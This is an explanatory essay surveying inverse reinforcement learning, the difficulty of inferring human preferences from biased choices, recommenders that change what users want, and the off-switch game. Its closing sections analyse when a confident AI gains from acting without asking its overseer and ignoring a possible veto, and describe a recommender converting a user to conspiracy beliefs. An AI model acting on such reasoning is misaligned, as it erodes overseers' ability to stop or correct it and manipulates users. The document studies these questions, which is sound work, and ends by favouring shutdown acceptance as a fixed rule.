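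Defenders of group agents sometimes reply that the sceptic's argument would also rule out people as agents, since a person can do nothing unless neurons fire. The comparison is weaker than it looks because employees, unlike neurons, can object, refuse or resign.

In *Organizations as Action Generators*, Starbuck (1983) questions whether organisations pursue goals at all. He argues that they mostly act without reflection and invent problems and goals afterwards to justify what they did. He adds that they change too little and that nearly all of them disappear within a few years. His argument is a useful warning against assuming that every routine reflects a strategy. It also suggests that agency comes in degrees. A court that checks its judgements for consistency has more agency than a company that repeats last year's budget, and a crowd at a bus stop has none. Whether a company can deserve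 blame is a separate moral question.

### Three kinds of agent compared

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms with systems of language-model agents. In a firm, managers set the goals and contracts shape employees' incentives. With language-model agents, a user or provider sets the goals and a reward function replaces the contract. Xian and colleagues think that engineers can learn from organisation theory, but caution against treating the agents as staff, because the agents lack human experience and don't reliably keep to their assigned roles over long exchanges.

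People, AI systems and organisations differ most in how their knowledge can be copied. An organisation can adopt another's routines through regulation, consultants or new employees, but unwritten skills often get lost. A developer can copy a model exactly, including its errors. Levitt and March warn that organisations exaggerate how much experience they gain from each other, because some of what they hear is their own knowledge repeated back to them. This risk is greater with identical models. If a hundred firms ask copies of the same model for advice and get the same answer, they have learned little more than one firm would have.

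In the table, the entries on sanctions concern what changes behaviour, whoever is to blame.

| | People | Language-model agents | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of limits** | Attention, memory, time and knowledge | Context window, computation, tools, training and budget | Members' limits, divided goals, and what gets lost in communication |
| **Speed of learning** | Sometimes one experience, sometimes years of practice | Immediate within the context window, but temporary; lasting change usually needs further training | Usually gradual, through changes to routines; lessons can outlast the members who learned them |
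| **Copying** | Slow and partial, through teaching and imitation | Exact and fast for anyone who has the weights | Partial; written rules travel better than unwritten skills |
| **Openness to inspection** | Others can ask for reasons, but people may not know or tell the real ones | Developers can log actions and examine weights, but only partly understand them | Investigators can read files and question members, but practice may differ from the written rules |
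| **Response to sanctions** | People may change course to avoid losing money, freedom or reputation | An agent has no money of its own to lose; developers can retrain, restrict or shut it down | Fines and lost business matter most when the people who make decisions bear the cost |

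## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

People often can't say exactly what they want, so developers also try to infer it from people's behaviour. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from what the agent does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000. Economists had already developed a closely related method, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

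Google Maps may be the largest published application of inferring preferences from people's choices. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A reward function built from these estimates is useful because it can score a new road before there are any trips on it for a system to copy.

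### From choices to rewards

An inverse reinforcement learning program guesses a person's reward function, predicts how she would act if the guess were correct, and adjusts the guess until the prediction matches her behaviour. The prediction requires a planner, which maps her reward function to her policy and includes her errors and biases. Most programs assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best one.

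A program that assumes the wrong planner can infer the opposite of what a person prefers. The commuter who takes the bus out of habit would be better off by 1 on the train, but at a beta of 1 she takes the train only 23% of the time. A program that uses the correct beta but leaves out her habit would conclude that the bus is better by log(0.77/0.23), or 1.2.

Even perfect choices can leave doubt about what a person wants. A driver who crosses a bridge every morning may like the bridge, or she may only want to reach the town beyond it. Seeing what she does when the bridge is closed would help show which. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the most informative setting in which to watch an expert. In simulated mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that went through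 the mazes in turn did with 100. The main results assume that the expert chooses as well as possible, apart from a known amount of randomness.

Observers may also not know what an agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients. Its record fits two different sets of beliefs about why they work. Suppose it then treats patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Under one set of beliefs, the first treatment would succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first would succeed 80% of the time and the second 40%. Observers therefore can't tell from the record which treatment the AI would choose for these patients, even if it always picks the one it expects to work best.

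### The doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a simulated woman, Alice, who sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is a poor plan whatever she wants. If she wants a doughnut, another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, and if she wants to eat at the café, she should keep walking.

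Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. In this model of impatience, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, and Alice values the café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. At the start, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six, so the doughnut counts as 6/5, or 1.2, and the café as 10/7, or 1.43. She heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts as the full 6 and the café, still two steps away, as 10/3, or 3.33, so she gives in and gets the doughnut.

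Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar wants and the same kind of impatience, but she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

A program that allows only for random error gets such people's preferences wrong. In one test, the same agent ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and that the café trip was a random mistake. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. This only slightly favours the café, but the probability rose when they gave the program less reason to expect random errors.

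They also asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, and temptation got the highest ratings. However, these people had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. With less background, the routes are more ambiguous. For example, if Beth's detour leads towards a noodle shop that is closed, she may simply have wanted noodles.

The program could infer that Alice was tempted only because its designers had included temptation among the possible explanations. They had also decided that the café's value before discounting shows what Alice really wants. Another observer might conclude that she likes doughnuts and has unrealistic ideas about her diet.

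### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a program could learn without such decisions. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function and a planner. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if it produces her actual policy. They assume that the program already knows what she would do in every situation, so that it has no shortage of data.

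Their first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the program can already predict everything she does.

Three pairs fit anyone's behaviour perfectly and explain nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

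| Reward function | Planner | Applied to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every action | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed policy | She wants nothing and ate the doughnut by reflex |
| 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wanted exactly that route and that doughnut |
| −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She disliked every step and took it for that reason |

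An AI that acts on the wrong pair could do a lot of damage. A policy's regret is how much less it achieves than the best policy would, measured by the person's true reward function. Drawing on work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The bound holds because wants can be reversed. Suppose that under the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, the best scores 10 and the worst scores 0. An AI whose policy scores 6 has a regret of 4. If the person wants exactly the opposite, the same policy scores −6 and the best possible score is 0, so the regret is 6. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so one of them must be at least 5. An AI that makes no assumptions about people therefore can't guarantee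 a regret below 5. This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones, so it doesn't make serious harm likely.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument runs as follows:

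1. Feeding a pair's reward function to its planner gives the person's policy. The program for a compatible pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A degenerate pair consists of the policy and a short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does". All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Now take a sensible pair, which captures the person's real wants and biases. Reverse its reward function, and have its planner reverse any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel out, so the policy stays the same. Two minus signs hardly lengthen the program, so the pair with the opposite wants is about as simple as the sensible one.

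Opposite wants can lead to the same action when people also hold different beliefs. A poker player with a full house might call because she wants her opponent's money and judges from the cards that her hand is probably better. She might also call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confident play that his hand is better. An observer who could look inside her reasoning might see whether she was relying on the cards or on her opponent's manner, but would first have to know what each part of her reasoning stood for.

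Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. It has to specify the strength of every bias and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

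They present this last claim as a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single character. But in any ordinary language the third step is hard to avoid, and that step alone means we can't use simplicity to choose between a reward function and its opposite.

### What modest assumptions can do

People routinely infer what others want and often agree, and nobody seriously believes that Alice dislikes everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that a program given a few of them can learn the rest from data.

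If we make the modest assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, we can rule out the planner that always picks the worst action, and the reversed version of any sensible pair. We can't rule out the idea that Alice wants to do exactly what she does, because that makes all her actions perfect. To exclude it, we also have to assume that her wants are more stable than her movements, for example that they concern meals rather than left and right turns. Assumptions of this kind seem to work well for route planning, where travellers have plenty of practice and their wants are fairly simple.

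They don't settle what Alice wants for lunch. If people mostly choose what they want, someone who has a doughnut on two trips out of three probably wants doughnuts. If the plans people make away from temptation show what they value, she wants the café. Asking her would help, but her answer is also behaviour, and trusting it over her actions is another normative assumption, though usually a sensible one. The theorems therefore matter most for ordinary disagreements like this, where both readings are plausible and further observation may not show which is right.

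### Learning people's errors from data

No designer can list every human bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead tried to have a program learn how a person turns goals into actions, biases included. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that allows only for random error can't tell whether she wanted to finish sooner but underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later but overestimated it.

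The experiments used simulated agents with known flaws moving around a grid. Some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too confident about where their moves would take them. In one version of the method, a neural network learned how an agent plans from its behaviour in tasks where the rewards were known. The program then used the learned planner to infer the rewards in new tasks. The other version had no known rewards and started from the assumption that the agent was close to optimal. Both versions also rely on the agent planning in the same way across similar tasks.

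Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. A program with an exact planner and a slightly wrong model of the agent did better. Better networks may have changed this result since 2019, but they can't remove the need for known rewards or nearly optimal behaviour, because that need follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems.

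### Which modelling errors are harmless

Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors still allow a program to infer correctly what the person wants. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate set out to find the exact conditions for this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

For a single choice, a wrong beta matters little. If someone with no particular habit takes the train 73% of the time, an observer who assumes a beta of 1 infers that they value the train more than the alternative by 1, while one who assumes a beta of 3 infers a difference of 0.33. Both rank the train first. A mistake about impatience is more serious because it can reverse the ranking. An observer who wrongly believes that Alice is patient will conclude from her choice at the shop door that she values a doughnut above the café.

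Skalse and Abate (2024) later concluded, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. For example, suppose a careless traveller has a beta of only 0.04 and would be better off by 1 on the train. She takes it 51% of the time. If a slight habit that the model leaves out lowers this to 49%, a program that uses her correct beta will infer that she would be better off by 1 on the bus. Such theorems can't show how often real people's habits mislead programs this badly.

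### Errors that reveal what people want

A person's mistake can be good evidence of what she wants if the observer understands the mistake. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie near a hole that a person might fall into. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever prize she values more, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more, so an observer can tell which one it is.

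Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a program can learn more about a person's reward function from biased choices than from perfectly rational ones, provided it models the bias correctly. A program that mistook the bias for random error sometimes did worse than one that made no inference at all.

Difficult decisions can also reveal what people want. A doctor who treats the obviously ill and sends home the obviously healthy shows little about how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. But if she treats patients with a 20% chance of illness and not those with a 15% chance, and decides consistently, she must consider a missed illness between 4 and 5.7 times as bad. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. Under some conditions, such decisions reveal a person's exact preferences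 even if she doesn't decide optimally.

### Limited attention, foresight and skill

Recent programs build particular human limits into the planner. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who notice only part of what is on the road. One driver drove over ice because she tended to overlook it. The researchers gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning program her true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, as if she enjoyed it. Even the best fit was poor, as the imitation drove more erratically than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original crossed about equally often.

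A model of attention fitted her behaviour better. The researchers used a version of it to recover the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, from about 12 minutes of driving each. But they assumed they knew the drivers' rewards, so the method infers people's errors when their wants are already known, and an assistant would need to infer both. They have not yet tested it on human drivers.

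*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 52 people crossing a road in one simulation and 47 people overtaking cars on a highway in another. Standard programs assume that people plan indefinitely far ahead, but the program in this paper lets foresight be short and vary with the situation. In new episodes, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers.

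Plain imitation, which doesn't infer what people want, predicted 69% and 79%. The old and new programs also inferred similar reward functions, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same program. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from a better account of how people act, with little sign that the new program inferred what they wanted more accurately.

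People also differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from several people who make different mistakes. For each person, the program keeps only the reward functions under which that person's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount. It then looks for reward functions that pass this test for everyone.

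They tried this on a grid with 20 shortcuts and 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew only one. The best policy should score highest under the inferred reward function. It fell short of the top score by 0.39 with one demonstrator and by only 0.04 with all 20. The gap stayed at about 0.55 under a standard method, which tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. In a second test, five demonstrators could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. A small language model trained on their work preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. With the standard method, it did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

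The method needs someone to specify how far each person's choices fall short of optimal. This number is a normative assumption and can't be inferred from behaviour alone. If it is too low, the program may exclude the true reward function, and if it is too high, the program keeps too many false ones.

### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods assume that a person has a reward function to find. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them. For example, one diner may refuse a steak out of concern for animals and another because of the price, but only the second would accept it if it were free.

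Some values may also not be comparable on a single scale. Someone torn between a job abroad and staying near her ageing parents may consider neither option better, but she isn't indifferent, because a slightly higher salary wouldn't decide it. A reward function has to rank one option above the other or score them equally. Even perfectly consistent preferences may be cruel, and the theory of rational choice doesn't rule this out.

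Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. An AI assistant would then follow the standards of a good assistant, as a nurse follows those of nursing, instead of maximising an estimate of what its user wants.

Their critique is a convincing warning against treating an inferred reward function as a full account of what is good for someone, but a less convincing reason to stop inferring preferences. A good assistant still has to find out what a particular user would like for lunch, and no agreed standard can list the answer for everyone. The people who negotiate the standards will also have their own preferences, which may be just as confused.

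People who defend using preferences to guide AI can also improve how they model those preferences. A reward function for someone buying steak can include how the animal lived as well as the price. For a daughter torn between options, a program can use a set of reward functions and rank two options only when all the functions give the same ranking. Neither change deals with cruel preferences, so some limits have to come from outside what the user wants.

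Standards are also useful when an assistant can't infer what someone wants from their choices. If it can't tell whether Alice would like help avoiding the doughnut shop, it could ask her before she sets out, and a standard for assistants could require it to ask.

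## Inferring what people want while they are still learning

A woman joins a film service without knowing which genres she likes. In the first month she tries comedies, documentaries and a musical, and then finds she likes thrillers most. A recommender that treats her early choices as evidence of settled tastes will keep offering her comedies. Most inverse reinforcement learning programs would make this mistake, because they assume a person already knows what she wants, even if she pursues it imperfectly.

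Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could work out an agent's rewards while the agent was still learning. Some later work, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), tried to infer the rewards from successive changes in the learner's policy. Whether an observer can do this for a person depends heavily on how that person learns.

### Two kinds of learner

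*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that sees every choice a learner makes but none of the rewards. After each choice, the predictor has to estimate how much the learner values each option.

Suppose first that the woman is a no-regret learner, so her average regret per film falls to zero, and that each film is worth between 0 and 1 to her. The predictor can find good films by copying her latest choice. Its first recommendation is a guess, which falls short of the best genre by at most 1. Each later one repeats her previous choice, so it falls short by exactly as much as that choice did. The predictor's total error is therefore at most 1 plus her total regret. If she loses 12 points by experimenting over 200 films, the predictor loses at most 13.

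Copying doesn't show how much she values the other genres, and for this kind of learner no method is guaranteed to find out. Suppose the service has only thrillers and comedies, and she watches a thriller every night from the start. She may value both genres at 0.5, or thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0. Her choices are the same and her regret is zero in both cases, so the predictor's estimate for comedies will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, however many nights of data it has. This matters when the service runs out of thrillers and has to decide whether a comedy would do instead.

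The second kind of learner gradually works out what each genre is worth to her and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula, with a beta that the predictor knows. Her choices then reveal the difference in value:

value of thrillers − value of comedies = (1/beta) × log(share of thrillers / share of comedies)

With a beta of 3, she will end up watching thrillers 50% of the time if she values the genres equally, 82% if thrillers are better by 0.5, and 95% if they are better by 1. The predictor can therefore use the share of thrillers she ends up watching to infer how much more she values them.

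Her early experiments distort the estimate less as she watches more films. Suppose thrillers are better by 0.5, and she chooses her first 20 films at random before settling into the 82% pattern. The predictor's estimate of the difference would average about 0.43 after 200 films and 0.49 after 2,000.

The predictor succeeds here because a Boltzmann learner with a fixed beta never stops trying any option, whereas a no-regret learner may stop watching comedies at once and leave no evidence about them. Providing that evidence leaves the learner worse off. In the last example, she keeps watching comedies 18% of the time and loses an average of 0.09 per film for as long as she uses the service.

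The result for Boltzmann learners reveals only the differences in value between options, and it applies only once the learner has tried every option, which could take a lifetime on a service with thousands of films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the model fits bounded rationality poorly, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly what each option is worth.

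They conjecture two guarantees for this learner, both for a single repeated choice and for settings where one choice affects the next. The first is that a predictor can match her choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices. The second, which would follow from the first, is that the predictor can identify her best option about as well. The proven result already comes close to the second, because if every estimated value is within 0.1 of the truth, the option the predictor ranks first is at most 0.2 worse than the best. But the proof doesn't cover the period before she has tried everything, when a recommender would be most useful.

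### What exploration gives away

An observer who knows how someone explores can learn more about what they want. If a viewer gives up on musicals after three films and on comedies after thirty, she probably found comedies closer in value to thrillers. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) used this idea to estimate the values of options from the choices of two standard types of bandit algorithm. With one of them, halving the gap in value between an option and the best one means the option gets tried about four times as often.

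This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which covers every no-regret learner. Some no-regret learners explore in a way that reveals nothing. For example, a learner can try options at random for a fixed period and then commit to the best one. Its regret per step still falls to zero, but an observer finds out only which option was best.

Even a more revealing learner has to spend time on inferior options for an observer to estimate their value accurately. The observer can therefore infer little from a person who quickly finds what she likes. Guo and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the average error in estimating an option's value is at least 1/16 divided by the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. Reducing the average error to 0.01 then takes at least 39 tries.

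Her choices also depend on her beliefs, which may be wrong. If the only documentary she has seen was dull, she may avoid others that she would have loved. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) therefore tries to recover a learner's current beliefs about how much the options differ in value, instead of the true values. The method works for a family of learners that choose at random, picking each option with a probability roughly proportional to how likely it is to be the best.

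In simulations, the method worked while the learner was still exploring, but it becomes unreliable once she settles on one option. This follows from the Boltzmann formula. At a beta of 1, a rise in the share of thrillers from 50% to 50.9% changes the inferred difference in value by 0.04, while a rise from 99% to 99.9% changes it by 2.3. When the share is close to 100%, a tiny error in measuring it therefore causes a large error in the estimate.

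### Helping someone who is still learning

A recommender can discover that the woman would love a good documentary only if it can choose what to show her as well as watch her choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a person and a robot who face a bandit problem together. In each round the person asks for an option, and the robot sees the request and decides which option she gets. She then experiences the reward, which the robot can't see.

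If she already knows what she wants and only makes random mistakes, the robot can give her whatever she has asked for most often. This can go badly wrong if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she always asks for whatever has been best so far, and her first documentary is dull. She then asks for thrillers, the robot supplies them, and she never sees another documentary, even if she would have preferred most of the others.

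A better robot gives her each option at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise gives her the one she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair will then almost always choose the best option in the long run, provided she most often requests the option with the highest average reward so far. The robot makes up for her failure to explore and relies on her requests to judge which option is best.

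People who learn poorly alone can be easier to help than people who learn well. Suppose someone repeats her request after a success and switches at random after a failure. On her own she does poorly, because a single failure makes her leave even the best option. But a robot helping her can infer from each request whether the last round succeeded, so it can keep a full record and choose as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this learner's regret with help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

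The robot needs a reasonable model of how the person learns. When it assumed that learners already knew what they wanted, its help left every type of learner but one worse off than no help. A robot trained to help one common type, which usually picks the best option so far and occasionally a random one, also improved the results of three other imperfect learners. A rough model of learning may therefore be enough, though some other mismatches between the learner the robot was trained to help and the one it actually helped made results worse.

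In another version, the robot could either choose an option itself or let the person choose. After training, the robot first tried every option so that the person could learn about them, then let her choose for a while, and finally chose the option she seemed to prefer.

These experiments used simple simulated strategies in place of real people. A real viewer might also resent getting a documentary when she asked for a thriller, so a film service would do better to suggest the documentary and let her decline.

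### When the system can change what people want

Chan and colleagues' robot changes what a person knows but not her tastes. In practice, a month of documentaries might change her tastes too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that when preferences can change, "serve the person's preferences" has several meanings that can conflict.

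In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them and would score each showing at −100. But a single showing turns him into a believer who scores each further one at +100. If the recommender leaves him alone, he goes back to his original views. What it should do depends on whose scores count:

| Whose scores count | What the recommender does | Main weakness |
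|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three rounds, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one round | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keeps him one | Prevents people from changing their minds |
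| Those Bob would have had without the recommender | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on the views they would have reached alone |
| Both Bobs', so that neither may end up worse off than if it did nothing | Leaves him alone | Often rules out doing anything |

Carroll and colleagues link the first reading to recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time, and the second to chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers. Both links depend on simplifying how these systems work. They compare eight readings in all and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful.

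Relying on a person's original wishes doesn't always protect him from harmful influence. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A system that serves his original wishes will push him to become a poet and remain one.

Making the system plan less far ahead isn't a reliable fix either. A recommender that considers only the next click won't start converting Bob, because the first showing scores −100. But it is rewarded for showing clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead discourages clickbait but makes converting Bob worthwhile.

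We can't tell from the scores alone which changes are bad. If the example involved violin practice, which a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would approve of the same influence. As with Alice and the doughnut shop, someone has to make a normative assumption. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wants are changing, in ways the friends find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

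### Measured changes in preferences

There is now direct evidence that AI systems shift what people say they want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (Participants could choose both.)

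Shi and colleagues assigned topics at random. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people told to discuss personal matters and by 9.5 points among those free to discuss anything. It fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal topics, so the passage of time can't explain the rise. However, they measured stated preferences and did not track whom people turned to.

The participants may have been learning, like the woman who discovered thrillers. In the team's shorter experiments, people rated an AI as more supportive after a five-minute conversation than they had expected beforehand. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. If the AI was better than they expected, the change could be a sensible correction.

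That explanation fits less well with a four-week trial in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with its users, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version or another every weekday. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet by the end of the month, the people who used these versions scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship, with no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

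Across all versions, 23% of users grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less. If these users had only been learning how good the AI was, they should have wanted it less as they came to like it less. The evidence isn't decisive, because the relationship-seeking versions were still slightly more engaging at the end, and much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Still, developers have a reason to distrust ratings from single conversations, which overstated how much people would like the relationship-seeking versions after a month.

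Recommenders can also have effects that outlast their use. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and three colleagues describe a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they turned it off. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identities may take much longer to change.

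Shi and colleagues propose that an AI could counteract its own influence by encouraging users to talk to other people as well, though they did not test this.

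## AI systems that rely on fallible human judgement

People also oversee AI systems. They approve plans, rate answers and check code with the same limited time, attention and information they have when choosing for themselves. An AI that relies on their judgement should allow for their mistakes, but if it expects too many, it has little reason to follow that judgement.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI has a reason to let a person stop it. An AI with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person, who then either approves it or switches the AI off. The AI aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what the plan is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance sets the plan's value, the person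 knows that value, and the AI knows only how likely each possible value is.

Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Asking a person who never errs yields 0.9 on average, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking such a person is never worse than the other options, and is better whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

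Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking then yields:

0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × e = 0.9 − e

This is more than 0.8 only if e is below 0.1. In general, if the plan is good with probability p, acting yields 2p − 1 and asking yields p − e, so asking is better only if e is below 1 − p, the probability that the plan is bad. An AI that is 99% sure of its plan has a reason to ask a person only if that person errs in fewer than one in a hundred decisions. If the AI is completely sure that the plan is good, it has no reason to ask anyone who might wrongly veto it.

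The result also depends on the stakes. If a bad plan is worth −5 instead of −1, acting yields 0.4 and asking yields 0.9 − 1.4e, so asking is better if the person errs less than about 36% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the overseer as Boltzmann-rational, so she errs less when more is at stake. In the original example, an overseer with a beta of 3 errs 5% of the time, and the AI asks her. One with a beta of 1 errs 27% of the time, and the AI goes ahead without her. For an AI whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve, they derived a general formula:

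incentive to ask = variance × S − |mean| × C

S is the average increase in her chance of approving the plan for each extra unit of its value. C is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. Variance × S measures what the AI gains from her knowledge, and |mean| × C measures what it would lose if she overruled it at random. As the AI becomes more certain of the plan's value, the variance shrinks towards zero and only the loss remains.

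An AI system is sometimes right to ignore its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

A designer could try to keep an AI deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this makes the AI less useful. Suppose the plan is good 90% of the time, the AI estimates the chance at 60%, and the overseer errs 30% of the time. The AI expects 0.2 from acting and 0.3 from asking, so it asks. It then averages 0.6, when acting would have averaged 0.8. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was larger when the AI had more plans to choose from.

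### Accepting shutdown as a fixed rule

In the off-switch game, the AI decides whether to defer to a person by estimating how good its plan is and how often the person errs. If those estimates are wrong, it may ignore her when she could have helped most. Suppose a good plan scores 1, a bad plan scores −1 and a blocked plan scores 0. An AI is 99% sure that each of its plans is good, but only 70% are, and its overseer errs 5% of the time. The AI acts without asking and scores 0.4 on average, when it would have scored 0.65 by asking.

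This is the main argument for making acceptance of shutdown a fixed rule that applies however confident the AI is. Microsoft has moved in this direction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) lists among the dangers it covers a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. In September 2026, the company published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

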